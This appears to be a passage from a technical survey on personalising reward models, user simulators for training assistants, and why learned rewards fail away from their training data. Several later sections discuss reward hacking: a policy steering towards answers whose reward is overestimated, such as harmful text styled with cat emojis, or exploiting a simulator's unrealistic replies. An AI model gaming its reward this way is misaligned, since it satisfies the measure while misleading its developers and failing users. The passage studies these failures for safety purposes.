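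VRF's uncertainty estimates may be as useful as its extra accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and how often it was right was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the shared model. A reward model that isn't overconfident is safer to train on when a stranger has given only two or three comparisons.

### Comparisons in the prompt

The easiest way to adapt a language model to a stranger is to put the person's past comparisons into the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained on such prompts respond to which answer the person preferred. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the past comparisons, so that the prompt described a person with the opposite taste. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same.

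The models did use the past comparisons. On UF-P-2, a dataset of users constructed to value different qualities in an answer, adding these comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for one of the two base models, but accuracy on the test data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions they had asked, which would not help predict what a stranger prefers.

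One version of test-time training changes the parameters in opposite directions for the preferred and rejected answers. In a simplified analysis, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the effect on the difference between two answers' scores. In the experiments, swapping the labels changed 78% of correct predictions. With the same base model, the method's test accuracy on UF-P-2 was 75%, compared with 70% for MRM and 50% for a shared model. On PersonalLLM, the figures were 61%, 58% and 49%. All these users were artificial, and the main results don't separate strangers from users seen in training, so the gain for strangers could be smaller.

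The shared model scored 49% on PersonalLLM, while a shared model scored 90.5% in Lee and colleagues' test on a dataset of the same name. Scores on PersonalLLM depend heavily on how researchers set up the users and choose the comparisons. If a shared model already predicts 90% of choices, adapting to the person can add at most ten percentage points.

### Judging without knowing the person

Some of a stranger's wishes are predictable from the question alone, and the test set *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many. It has 2,830 questions about art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers the points and one that avoids them. Human annotators scored the first kind at about 4.9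 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the second at about 1.5. Both sets scored well on factual accuracy and relevance.

A reward model has to pick which of two answers suits the user. No model got above 76% in any of the three domains, and the best, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 72% and 76%. By default, the models saw only the question and the two answers, so the scores measure how often what one user wants matches what looks good in general, not how well a model adapts to a person. The scores may overstate even that match, because the unsuitable answers also scored slightly lower on helpfulness and Gemini-3-Flash had written all the answers.

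Adding up to ten of the user's earlier questions to the prompt lowered the reward models' accuracy. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict from this history which points the user would want covered, and gave its predictions to the reward models. Accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. When given the user's actual list of points, the reward models were almost always right. It is therefore much harder to work out what a person wants than to recognise an answer that provides it.

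Higher accuracy on comparisons is useful only if it also leads to better answers. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 candidates, and 0.37 when it provided the reward for training. With only six models, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance, though two older benchmarks did worse. A model can also learn during training to exploit errors in the reward model that a fixed set of comparisons never reveals.

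### Simulated people and real ones

Reported gains from adapting to a person tend to be larger when the people are more artificial. Test-time training gained 25 points over a shared model on UF-P-2. VRF gained 4.6 points over a shared model on PersonalLLM, 2.0 on Reddit TLDR and 1.4 on PRISM. Simulated people make the task easier because they are consistent and researchers can build in as much disagreement as they like. They may also differ from one another in exactly the way the model assumes. A PersonalLLM user combines several reward models, and an artificial rater in the 13-trait experiment adds up likes and dislikes, so a weighted sum of features is a natural fit for both.

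As a partial remedy, Barreto and colleagues replaced raters with publicly available reward models, each of which reflects the average judgement of many people. They trained on all but one of these models, used the remaining one as the stranger, and kept only comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. After 50 adaptation examples, the reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with individual people, who differ more than averages do. The small gains on PRISM and Reddit TLDR don't yet support that expectation, although those tests used other methods and also included comparisons on which people agree.

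It's also unclear how much more accurately a model could predict real people's choices. If people often chose differently when shown the same pair twice, even a perfect model of a person would fall well short of 100% accuracy. So 65% could be close to the maximum, or the model could still be missing most of a person's taste.

A reward model can be trained on people's own writing instead of their comparisons between answers. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a language model write many candidate answers and measured how closely the wording of each matched what the user had written. The best match improved as the number of candidates grew, but selecting answers with general-purpose reward models captured only a small part of this improvement. A small scoring network trained on such matches did better than all four 8-billion-parameter reward models on each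 of nine datasets. The network has no user-specific parameters and takes its information about each person from their history, so it can score answers for a stranger without asking them anything. But word overlap rewards imitation of the person's style, and people often ask an assistant for something they couldn't have written themselves.

In the tests with real people, the strangers in PRISM were other PRISM participants, and those in Reddit TLDR were other annotators doing the same task. Both tests therefore satisfy the bound's main assumption almost by design. Even with more raters, they wouldn't show how well the methods work for people who would never have joined either study.

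## Users who behave differently from the simulated ones

A reward model only scores an assistant's answers, whereas a user replies to them, and the reply determines what the assistant has to deal with next. Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than developers can arrange with real people, so a user simulator usually supplies the replies. A new user can want exactly what the simulated users wanted and still lead the assistant into situations that never arose in training.

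### The user as part of the environment

From the assistant's side, the rule for the next state combines how the user acts with what follows from it:

Pr(s′ | s, a; h) = Σ h(u | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, u)

Here a is the assistant's action, the sum runs over the user's possible actions u, and T is the rule for the next state once both have acted. In a kitchen, T includes water boiling and pans burning. In a chat, T only adds the two messages to the conversation, so all the uncertainty about the next state comes from the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the effect of an action as text, treats a user's reply the same way as the web page that follows a click.

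Small differences in behaviour add up over a conversation. Suppose a simulated user gives vague answers to 2% of the assistant's questions and a real user to 20%. If the assistant asks four questions, the chance of at least one vague answer is 8% with the simulated user and 59% with the real one. The real user is 10,000 times as likely to give four vague answers. Because the state is the whole conversation so far, one unfamiliar kind of reply makes every later state unfamiliar.

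Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, bound the loss of an assistant that treats a new user like a similar training user. If the two want the same thing and differ only in behaviour, the bound becomes

loss ≤ I · √(2κ) · r_max / (1 − γ)²

r_max is the largest reward in one step. κ is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the two users' actions in any state. I runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the user's action can change the next state. In a chat it is 1, because a different reply always produces a different conversation.

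With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10. The bound reaches 10 if the two users act differently one time in twenty in even one situation, and from that point on it is uninformative. A difference in rewards is less damaging, because its part of the bound contains 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ)². An unexpected reply can lower the immediate reward and also change the states in which the assistant has to act afterwards.

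Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that a fixed policy, which ignores how the user has acted so far, can do arbitrarily badly. Their alternative starts with many kinds of user, which someone must supply for training, and prepares the best policy for each. It then estimates from the user's actions which kind is closest and switches to the matching policy.

### Partners who play like the agent

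The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. Training with one is called self-play, and it produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft without playing a person in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that self-play worked because those games are competitive. In their example of a competitive game, an agent that expects a perfect opponent chooses a move that earns it 3 points, or 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, an agent that expects a perfect partner chooses a move that earns the pair 8 points, but if the partner makes a mistake they get 1, the worst possible result.

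They tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it for 20 points. Suppose one pot needs one more onion, another soup is ready to serve, and the person is heading for the plates. An agent that expects the person to play perfectly assumes they will turn round and fetch the onion, so it goes for a plate too.

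The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a model that imitates people, and trained an agent with this model as its partner. They used the other half to build a second imitation model to stand in for a new person. Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of agents that learned together, scored very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the stand-in. They struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the first imitation model did much better with the stand-in, though an agent trained with the stand-in itself did better still.

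The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher in most kitchens, and the difference was statistically significant in some. The model predicted these people's actions much less accurately than the stand-in's, so even an inaccurate model of human play was more useful than none. This did not hold for every method, because an agent that relied on the imitation model's predictions to plan its moves sometimes got stuck when its partner acted differently.

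### Partners with other conventions and other tastes

Recording people is slow, so several groups have tried to produce varied partners without human data. Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, trains many pairs of agents separately. Each pair tends to settle on its own convention, such as who fetches the plates. It also keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each agent. The final agent then trains with all of these partners and has to work out during each game which one it is playing with.

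*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that searches for partners with different conventions. In a test with people in one Overcooked kitchen, the average score with an expert human partner was 3.25, and only the agent trained by this method exceeded it (p = 0.045). The convention found by ordinary self-play suited people's actions in only half the situations where conventions mattered. The result supports variety among partners, but it comes from a single kitchen and is only just significant.

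All these partners still try to score as many points as possible, so an agent trained with them can be unprepared for people with other preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner that fictitious co-play produced made only onion soup. When a person who disliked onions started a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners added onions to the pot, making a mixed soup that matched no order.

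Yu and colleagues give each training partner its own hidden reward function. As in the work on successor features, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which here are events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The researchers draw the weights at random, and each partner learns to maximise its hidden reward while a second agent maximises the game's score. They then discard partners that behave much like others and train the final agent with the rest. The final agent is rewarded only for the game's score, but it learns to help with tomato soup because that is the best way to score points with a partner who insists on tomatoes.

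Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed strategy a person might follow is optimal under some hidden reward function. This offers limited reassurance, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere makes all strategies optimal. In practice, coverage depends on which events the developer lists and which weights are sampled. The proof also doesn't cover people who adjust to the agent during the game. Even so, their agent scored higher than agents trained by earlier methods when paired with imitation models, hand-written partners and real people, and the real people also rated it the most helpful. Its training used no human data.

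### Learning to recognise a user from their movements

An agent trained with many partners still has to recognise the one it is helping. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies this with simulated robots that help people with limited arm movement. In one task, the robot scratches an itch on the person's right arm. Only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer its location from how the person moves.

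Their method, PALM, uses a neural network to condense the last four steps of the interaction into four numbers. A second network has to predict the person's next movement from these numbers, so they need to capture what distinguishes this person from others. The robot's policy receives the numbers and its own observations. After deployment the robot gets no reward, but it can still observe how the person moves and keep improving its predictions. In the experiments, it did so after 2,500 steps with the same person, or two and a half minutes.

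A simpler task shows what the four numbers encode. The robot has to push a person towards a hidden target somewhere on a circle, and when the robot touches them, the person pushes back at a right angle to the target's direction. He and colleagues trained the robot with 36 simulated people whose targets lay on three quarters of the circle and tested it with 12 whose targets lay on the remaining quarter. Although the robot never received the targets' angles as input, the numbers for the training people formed a ring with a gap, and those for many of the new people fell in the gap.

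For the itch task, the researchers trained the robot with itches on three parts of the arm and tested it with itches on a fourth. They made the task harder in stages, first by spreading the itches over the whole arm and then by adding people who move less. In the table, a score of 1 means the robot did as well as one that knows the hidden information.

| Task | People within the training range | People outside it | Outside it, after adaptation | Ordinary recurrent network, outside it |
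|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The same, with three activity levels | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

PALM did better than the ordinary network with people outside the training range, but its score still fell a lot. In the reaching task it almost halved, even though no new target was more than 45 degrees from the part of the circle used in training. Adaptation recovered 0.05 of the 0.34 lost, which may be due to chance because the standard deviation between training runs was 0.10 or more. The gain of 0.03 in the last task is more convincing because the runs differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. However, the robot also did poorly in that task with people like those it had trained with, so coverage was not its main problem.

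All the people in these tests were simulated. He et al. had no systematic way to generate realistic and varied human movements, and they expect that helping real people will require more realistic training populations.

### Changing only the simulated user

A developer can tell one language model to play the user, without training it for the role, while another learns to be the assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues tested how well this prepares an assistant for real people. They used the same algorithm to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulated user. Two other language models, the same ones each time and with the same instructions, scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on how well it served the user's aim, which the assistant couldn't see.

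All the simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The most common approach is only to prompt the model with an aim and instructions to act like a user, for instance by being vague at first and making occasional mistakes. A model playing this role tends to be cooperative and predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get frustrated. The alternative was to fine-tune the model to write users' messages, using about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

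The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Two anonymous assistants answered each message side by side. The participant picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the initial assistant, so people noticed no improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the initial assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player. The 95% confidence intervals for these two results start at 54.3% and 53.4%, so both are above 50%.

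### First messages and later replies

Two intermediate simulators help separate coverage of starting states from coverage of later behaviour. One opened each conversation with a real user's first message from WildChat and had the role-player write the rest. The other did the same but also gave the role-player a random manner, such as impatience or careless typing. The fine-tuned simulator also started from real first messages, so it differed from these two only in the user messages that followed.

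Suh and colleagues compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and language models check that reply against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user in training | First message | Requirements met (%) | Wins against the initial assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 51.1 | – |
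| Role-player | Simulated | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-player | Real | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Role-player with random manner | Real | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | Real | 61.5 | 68.4 |

Replacing simulated first messages with real ones raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points. Replacing the role-player's later messages with the fine-tuned simulator's raised it by another 4.9. Both kinds of coverage therefore mattered, and later behaviour mattered somewhat more. This split is approximate, because the effect of each change might depend on the other and no simulator combined simulated first messages with realistic later ones. It also comes only from WildBench, because the people in the user study never tried the intermediate assistants.

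Compared with the basic role-player, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. A realistic simulated user matters most where a good answer depends on what the user says during the conversation. The mathematics result fits the earlier finding that an assistant can learn to solve mathematics problems from almost any prompts.

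Making the role-player more capable didn't help. The assistant met 57.7% of requirements with the original role-player, 57.5% with a newer model of the same size, and 59.2% with a newer model of 32 billion parameters, a difference within the margin of error. Making the fine-tuned simulator larger did help. Versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements, though only the step to 32 billion was clearly more than chance. A larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately, whereas a more capable role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a user.

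### Testing with a different simulated user

Most earlier projects tested an assistant with the same simulator it had trained with. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, and also with a second fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with. This second simulator had learned from WildChat conversations with other assistants in a different period. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

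| Simulated user in the test | Initial assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with role-player, real first message | Trained with role-player, random manner | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, random manner | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
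| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest with all five test users, including the four it had not trained with. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored almost as high when that role-player was the test user, but about ten points lower with either fine-tuned simulator. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the role-player and real first messages fell further behind as the conversation went on, but the gap stayed about the same with the role-player it had trained with. The bound for users with the same goal allows for this accumulation.

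Testing with an unfamiliar simulator ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but it can still overstate progress. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points above the initial assistant even when tested with the fine-tuned simulators, whereas people had no preference between the two. The judges that scored these tests had also provided the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to raise its scores in ways that people don't care about.

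### Learning from recorded conversations without a simulator

A developer can also avoid simulated users by cutting off a recorded conversation after any user message and training the assistant to write the next reply. Each training episode starts in a state that a real user helped create and ends after one reply.

Suh and colleagues trained an assistant this way with the same judges. On WildBench it met 61.0% of requirements, about the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than any of the three trained with role-players. WildBench suits this method because it tests a single reply to a recorded conversation. In conversations of several turns with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher.

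The recordings cover real users' behaviour well, but the assistant replies in them came from older models, so some states may never occur with the new one. Training for a single reply also gives no reward for a question that only helps two turns later. These results suggest that recorded conversations are better than a role-player, and that a simulator is worth the extra effort mainly when it has been trained on data from real people and the task takes several turns.

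### Simulated customers and real ones

Customer service allows a more direct comparison of simulated users with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant changes flight bookings or handles returns for a customer played by a language model. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in 165 of the test's tasks, all with the same assistant, based on GPT-5.2.

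The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100, that compare simulated customers with human ones. Four cover how customers write, how much information they give at once, how they handle uncertainty and how they react to problems. The fifth covers how often the assistant succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth covers the ratings customers give it afterwards. The score for each measure of behaviour is twice the lower of the two groups' rates, divided by the sum of both rates and multiplied by 100. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48.

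The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 for resemblance to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers wrote long, polite messages, gave more details at once and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and most general-purpose simulators overstated its performance with people.

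The simulators' feedback also differed from people's. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as much more human-like than people did, by about half the length of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. The test's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, also agreed poorly with people. People judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures.

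The four fine-tuned simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested did badly, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2, which seems to conflict with the results of Suh and colleagues. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on data from WildChat users, much like the successful simulator above, but it scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

The two studies measured different things, and a simulator can be useful for training without resembling people perfectly. The tasks also differed. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and conditions, whereas WildChat users mostly pursue open-ended aims. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to these small models' difficulty with complex instructions, and Suh and colleagues had expected a simulator trained on WildChat to struggle on τ-bench. A simulator has its own training distribution, so fine-tuning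 it on human conversations helps most when the people in them were doing something similar to the task it will simulate.

Describing real customers in the prompt isn't a simple remedy. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a description based on their findings for 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the assistant's success rate rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

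The human baseline has limits too. The participants were acting out instructions, and most spoke English and lived in the United States. Someone whose flight has really been cancelled may be less patient than a paid participant playing that role.

### When a simulated user is good enough

Some evidence is more favourable to simulation. *UserRL* (2025) trained assistants with simulated users in eight environments. The assistants became more effective and needed fewer turns, and the improvement carried over to other simulated users and, in some evaluations, to real people. AssistanceZero also trained with a simulated player and then helped real people. Yu and colleagues' agents worked well with people after training only with artificial partners.

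A simulator may not have to resemble people in every respect. In the τ-bench study, GPT-4o's writing was among the least human-like, but it came closest to people on success rates among the 16 simulators with detailed results. Its average error across levels of difficulty was 9.6 percentage points, while groups of people differed from one another by 8.1. That may be accurate enough for comparing many assistants cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, with people.

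Training demands more of a simulator than testing does, because the assistant changes in response to the simulator. The fine-tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues learned how people reply to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the new assistant moves away from the way those models write, the simulator has to reply to messages unlike any in its data, and its replies may become unrealistic. The assistant can then earn reward by steering the conversation towards replies that no person would give. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or regularly collecting new conversations with people and retraining the simulator on them. Simulating fewer turns limits the errors, but it also gives the assistant less chance to learn that an early question can be useful later.

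## How a learned reward fails outside its training region

Like a user simulator, a reward model is accurate near the data it learned from, but training then moves the assistant away from those data. Raters usually compare answers from an early version of the assistant, and after some reinforcement learning the assistant writes answers unlike any they judged.

### Why the policy finds the errors

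Fitting keeps the reward model's error small on average over the data distribution D. What matters afterwards is the error where the new policy π goes. If R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one, the reward model overstates the policy's return by

1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s, a) · (R̂(s, a) − R(s, a))

where d_π is the policy's occupancy. As long as π behaves like the policy that produced the data, d_π is close to D and the overstatement is small. As with the earlier diner who is allergic to nuts, a large error on a rare state-action pair hardly affects the fit, but it counts in full once π visits that pair all the time.

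Such errors do more harm than they would if the policy met them only by chance, because optimisation steers the policy towards actions whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the best familiar dish is worth 5 points to a diner, and the reward model scores it correctly. The model also scores unfamiliar dishes, each truly worth 3, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. If any unfamiliar dish scores above 5, the assistant serves a dish worth only 3. The chance of this is 21% with ten unfamiliar dishes and 90% with 100. Scores that are too low don't cause this loss, because the assistant never makes those dishes. A reward model therefore has to be reliable wherever optimisation leads the policy, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, and predicting the existing labels well doesn't ensure this.

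### When a small error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out when a low average error guarantees a good policy. Fluri's own summary of the paper, which he signs as Lukas (2025), starts from an allowed error ε and an allowed regret L. A data distribution D is safe for these two values if, for every reward model R̂ that satisfies

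average over D of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range(R) ≤ ε

every policy that is optimal for R̂ has a true regret below L. Here range(R) is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A single reward model that meets the error limit and still leads to a regret of L or more makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

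If D gives every state-action pair some probability, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · range(J)/range(R) · min D(s, a) · L

where range(J) is the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest pair in the data.

Suppose this rarest pair makes up one millionth of the data and we allow a regret of 0.1. The product (1 − γ) · range(J)/range(R) can't exceed 1, because the reward at each step always lies between the lowest and highest rewards. Even if the product equals 1, ε has to be below 0.1 × 10⁻⁶/√2, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

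The smallest probability matters because, with an average error of one in a million, the model could be wrong about the rarest pair by the full range of the reward, which is enough to make the worst action look like the best. An average error of 7 × 10⁻⁸ limits the error on that pair to 7% of the range. Fluri and colleagues prove that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so no other proof could relax it much.

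This requirement can't realistically be met in chat. A ten-word reply from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can take 10³⁰ forms, so at least one of them has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ or less, and the limit on ε shrinks in proportion to that probability.

### Bad policies that the data hardly cover

In practice, a developer trains the reward model until its error stops falling and has to accept the remaining error, ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data distribution D is unsafe for that ε whenever some policy with a regret of at least L visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than a fraction ε of the data.

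The proof constructs the harmful reward model. Suppose the limit on average error, ε, is 0.1%, and a useless policy does nothing but open and close the fridge, which accounts for 0.05% of the data. A reward model could give the top reward to opening and closing the fridge and be exactly right about everything else. Its average error would be at most 0.05%, which is within the limit. But the fridge policy would earn the top reward at every step, so no other policy could score higher.

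Lukas gives an example from chat. Raters teach the reward model to reward refusals of dangerous requests and to penalise harmful answers, but they can't judge harmful answers in every possible style. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space is so unlike the training data that the reward model could score it highly with almost no effect on its training error, and reinforcement learning may then find that style.

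No data distribution is safe if there are enough bad policies. If ε is 1% and no two of 100 bad policies share a state-action pair, then at least one policy's pairs make up at most 1% of the data, however the developer collects it. A chat assistant can have this many bad policies because it can give wrong answers in far more than 100 styles.

Fluri and colleagues also showed that, when training doesn't penalise moving away from a reference policy, the distribution D is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Any mixture of two safe distributions is therefore safe. But working out the inequalities requires the true reward function, which the developer doesn't have.

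### Why staying near a reference policy doesn't remove the problem

Developers usually apply such a penalty. They subtract from the reward λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is larger for rarer answers, but it grows slowly. Always giving an answer that has probability p under the reference policy incurs a penalty of λ · ln(1/p). If the answer becomes a thousand times rarer, the penalty rises by only 6.9λ, while an error in its score adds a thousand times less to the average error.

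Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times. The policy that best balances score and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/λ). If the reward model scores the harmful answer 1.6 points above all the others, this policy gives it 90% of the time. If the answer is really a point worse than the others, the reward model's score is off by 2.6 points, but this adds only 2.6 millionths of a point to its average error on the reference policy's answers. A set of 100,000 comparisons between pairs of those answers has about an 80% chance of not including the harmful one.

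Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. If every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, comparisons of the reference policy's answers are unsafe, whatever the mix of prompts. Adding starting states therefore doesn't help, because the comparisons would still include too few of those bad answers. They also prove a weak guarantee for training with a penalty: if the error is small enough, the new policy will be better than the reference policy.

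All these theorems concern the worst case among reward models with a low error, including models that no training run would produce. A network tends to score similar answers alike, so it might still give a harmful answer a low score despite the emojis. The theorems also assume that the policy fully optimises the learned reward, whereas real training stops earlier. Lukas expects trained networks to do better than the worst case and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice come from this mechanism. Only experiments can show how often it occurs.

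### Training a fresh policy on an old reward

A developer who trains next year's assistant on this year's reward model relies on that model to score behaviour it may never have scored before. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. They trained one policy, the sampler, alongside the reward model. The sampler kept supplying new behaviour for comparison, so new labels could correct the reward model's errors on that behaviour. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train a second policy, the relearner, from scratch, with no new labels to correct errors on the relearner's behaviour.

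In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. An artificial rater made 2,000 comparisons between 50-step stretches. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained between comparisons, so that it trained for one million steps in total in some runs and eight million in others. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five relearners on each model. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners.

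McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of comparisons caused the effect. The sampler with more training soon ran well, so the rater mostly compared examples of good running. The reward model was therefore trained on little data from the transition from stumbling to running, where a new policy has to begin. The hypothesis fits the data but is untested, and the effect didn't appear in a small grid world.

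Another grid world had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers mostly stayed in that room, so the comparisons covered little of the outer room. The reward networks gave very high scores to some places outside the data, with no basis in the true reward. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

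The researchers then averaged the scores of five networks, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons. The false high scores shrank because the networks' scores for the outer room differed, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function. Fresh policies trained on the corrected rewards performed close to optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. A reward function that passes a relearning test can therefore fail it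 when policies are trained for longer.

### Moving a learned reward to new starts and goals

The relearners faced the same task as the samplers. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also changed where episodes started and what the goal was. It used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward function that explains a set of demonstrations.

The usual methods raise the reward of states in the demonstrations and lower it elsewhere. In one test, four demonstrations approached the centre of a flat area from different directions. AIRL, an established method, learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four paths and low between them. BC-IRL, the researchers' own method, instead adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it acts like the demonstrator. The policy explores as it trains, so the reward must also guide it where the demonstrations never went. In the same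 test, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose towards the centre from every side.

New policies then trained on these rewards from starting states that didn't overlap with the old ones. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward and 0.53 with the AIRL reward. After 15 million steps, AIRL's figure had fallen to 0.08. The AIRL reward was highest in nearly the right place, but it was flat between the paths and so gave the policy no direction there. Longer training may therefore overcome a learned reward that is merely uninformative outside its data, but it makes matters worse if the reward is falsely high there.

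The team also tested a simulated robot arm that has to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. In the 100 demonstrations, the goals lay in a cube with 20 cm sides. The test goals came from one of three larger cubes, either from anywhere in the cube or only from the part outside the training cube. The training cube fills 51%, 13% and 5% of the larger cubes. The table gives success rates in percent for new policies trained on the learned rewards in the test setting, and for the old policies without further training.

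| Side of test cube | Test goals | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Old AIRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | Whole cube | 100 | 96 | 94 | 89 |
| 40 cm | Whole cube | 100 | 94 | 70 | 57 |
| 55 cm | Whole cube | 76 | 34 | 48 | 38 |
| 25 cm | New part only | 100 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 40 cm | New part only | 100 | 88 | 70 | 58 |
| 55 cm | New part only | 78 | 34 | 49 | 42 |

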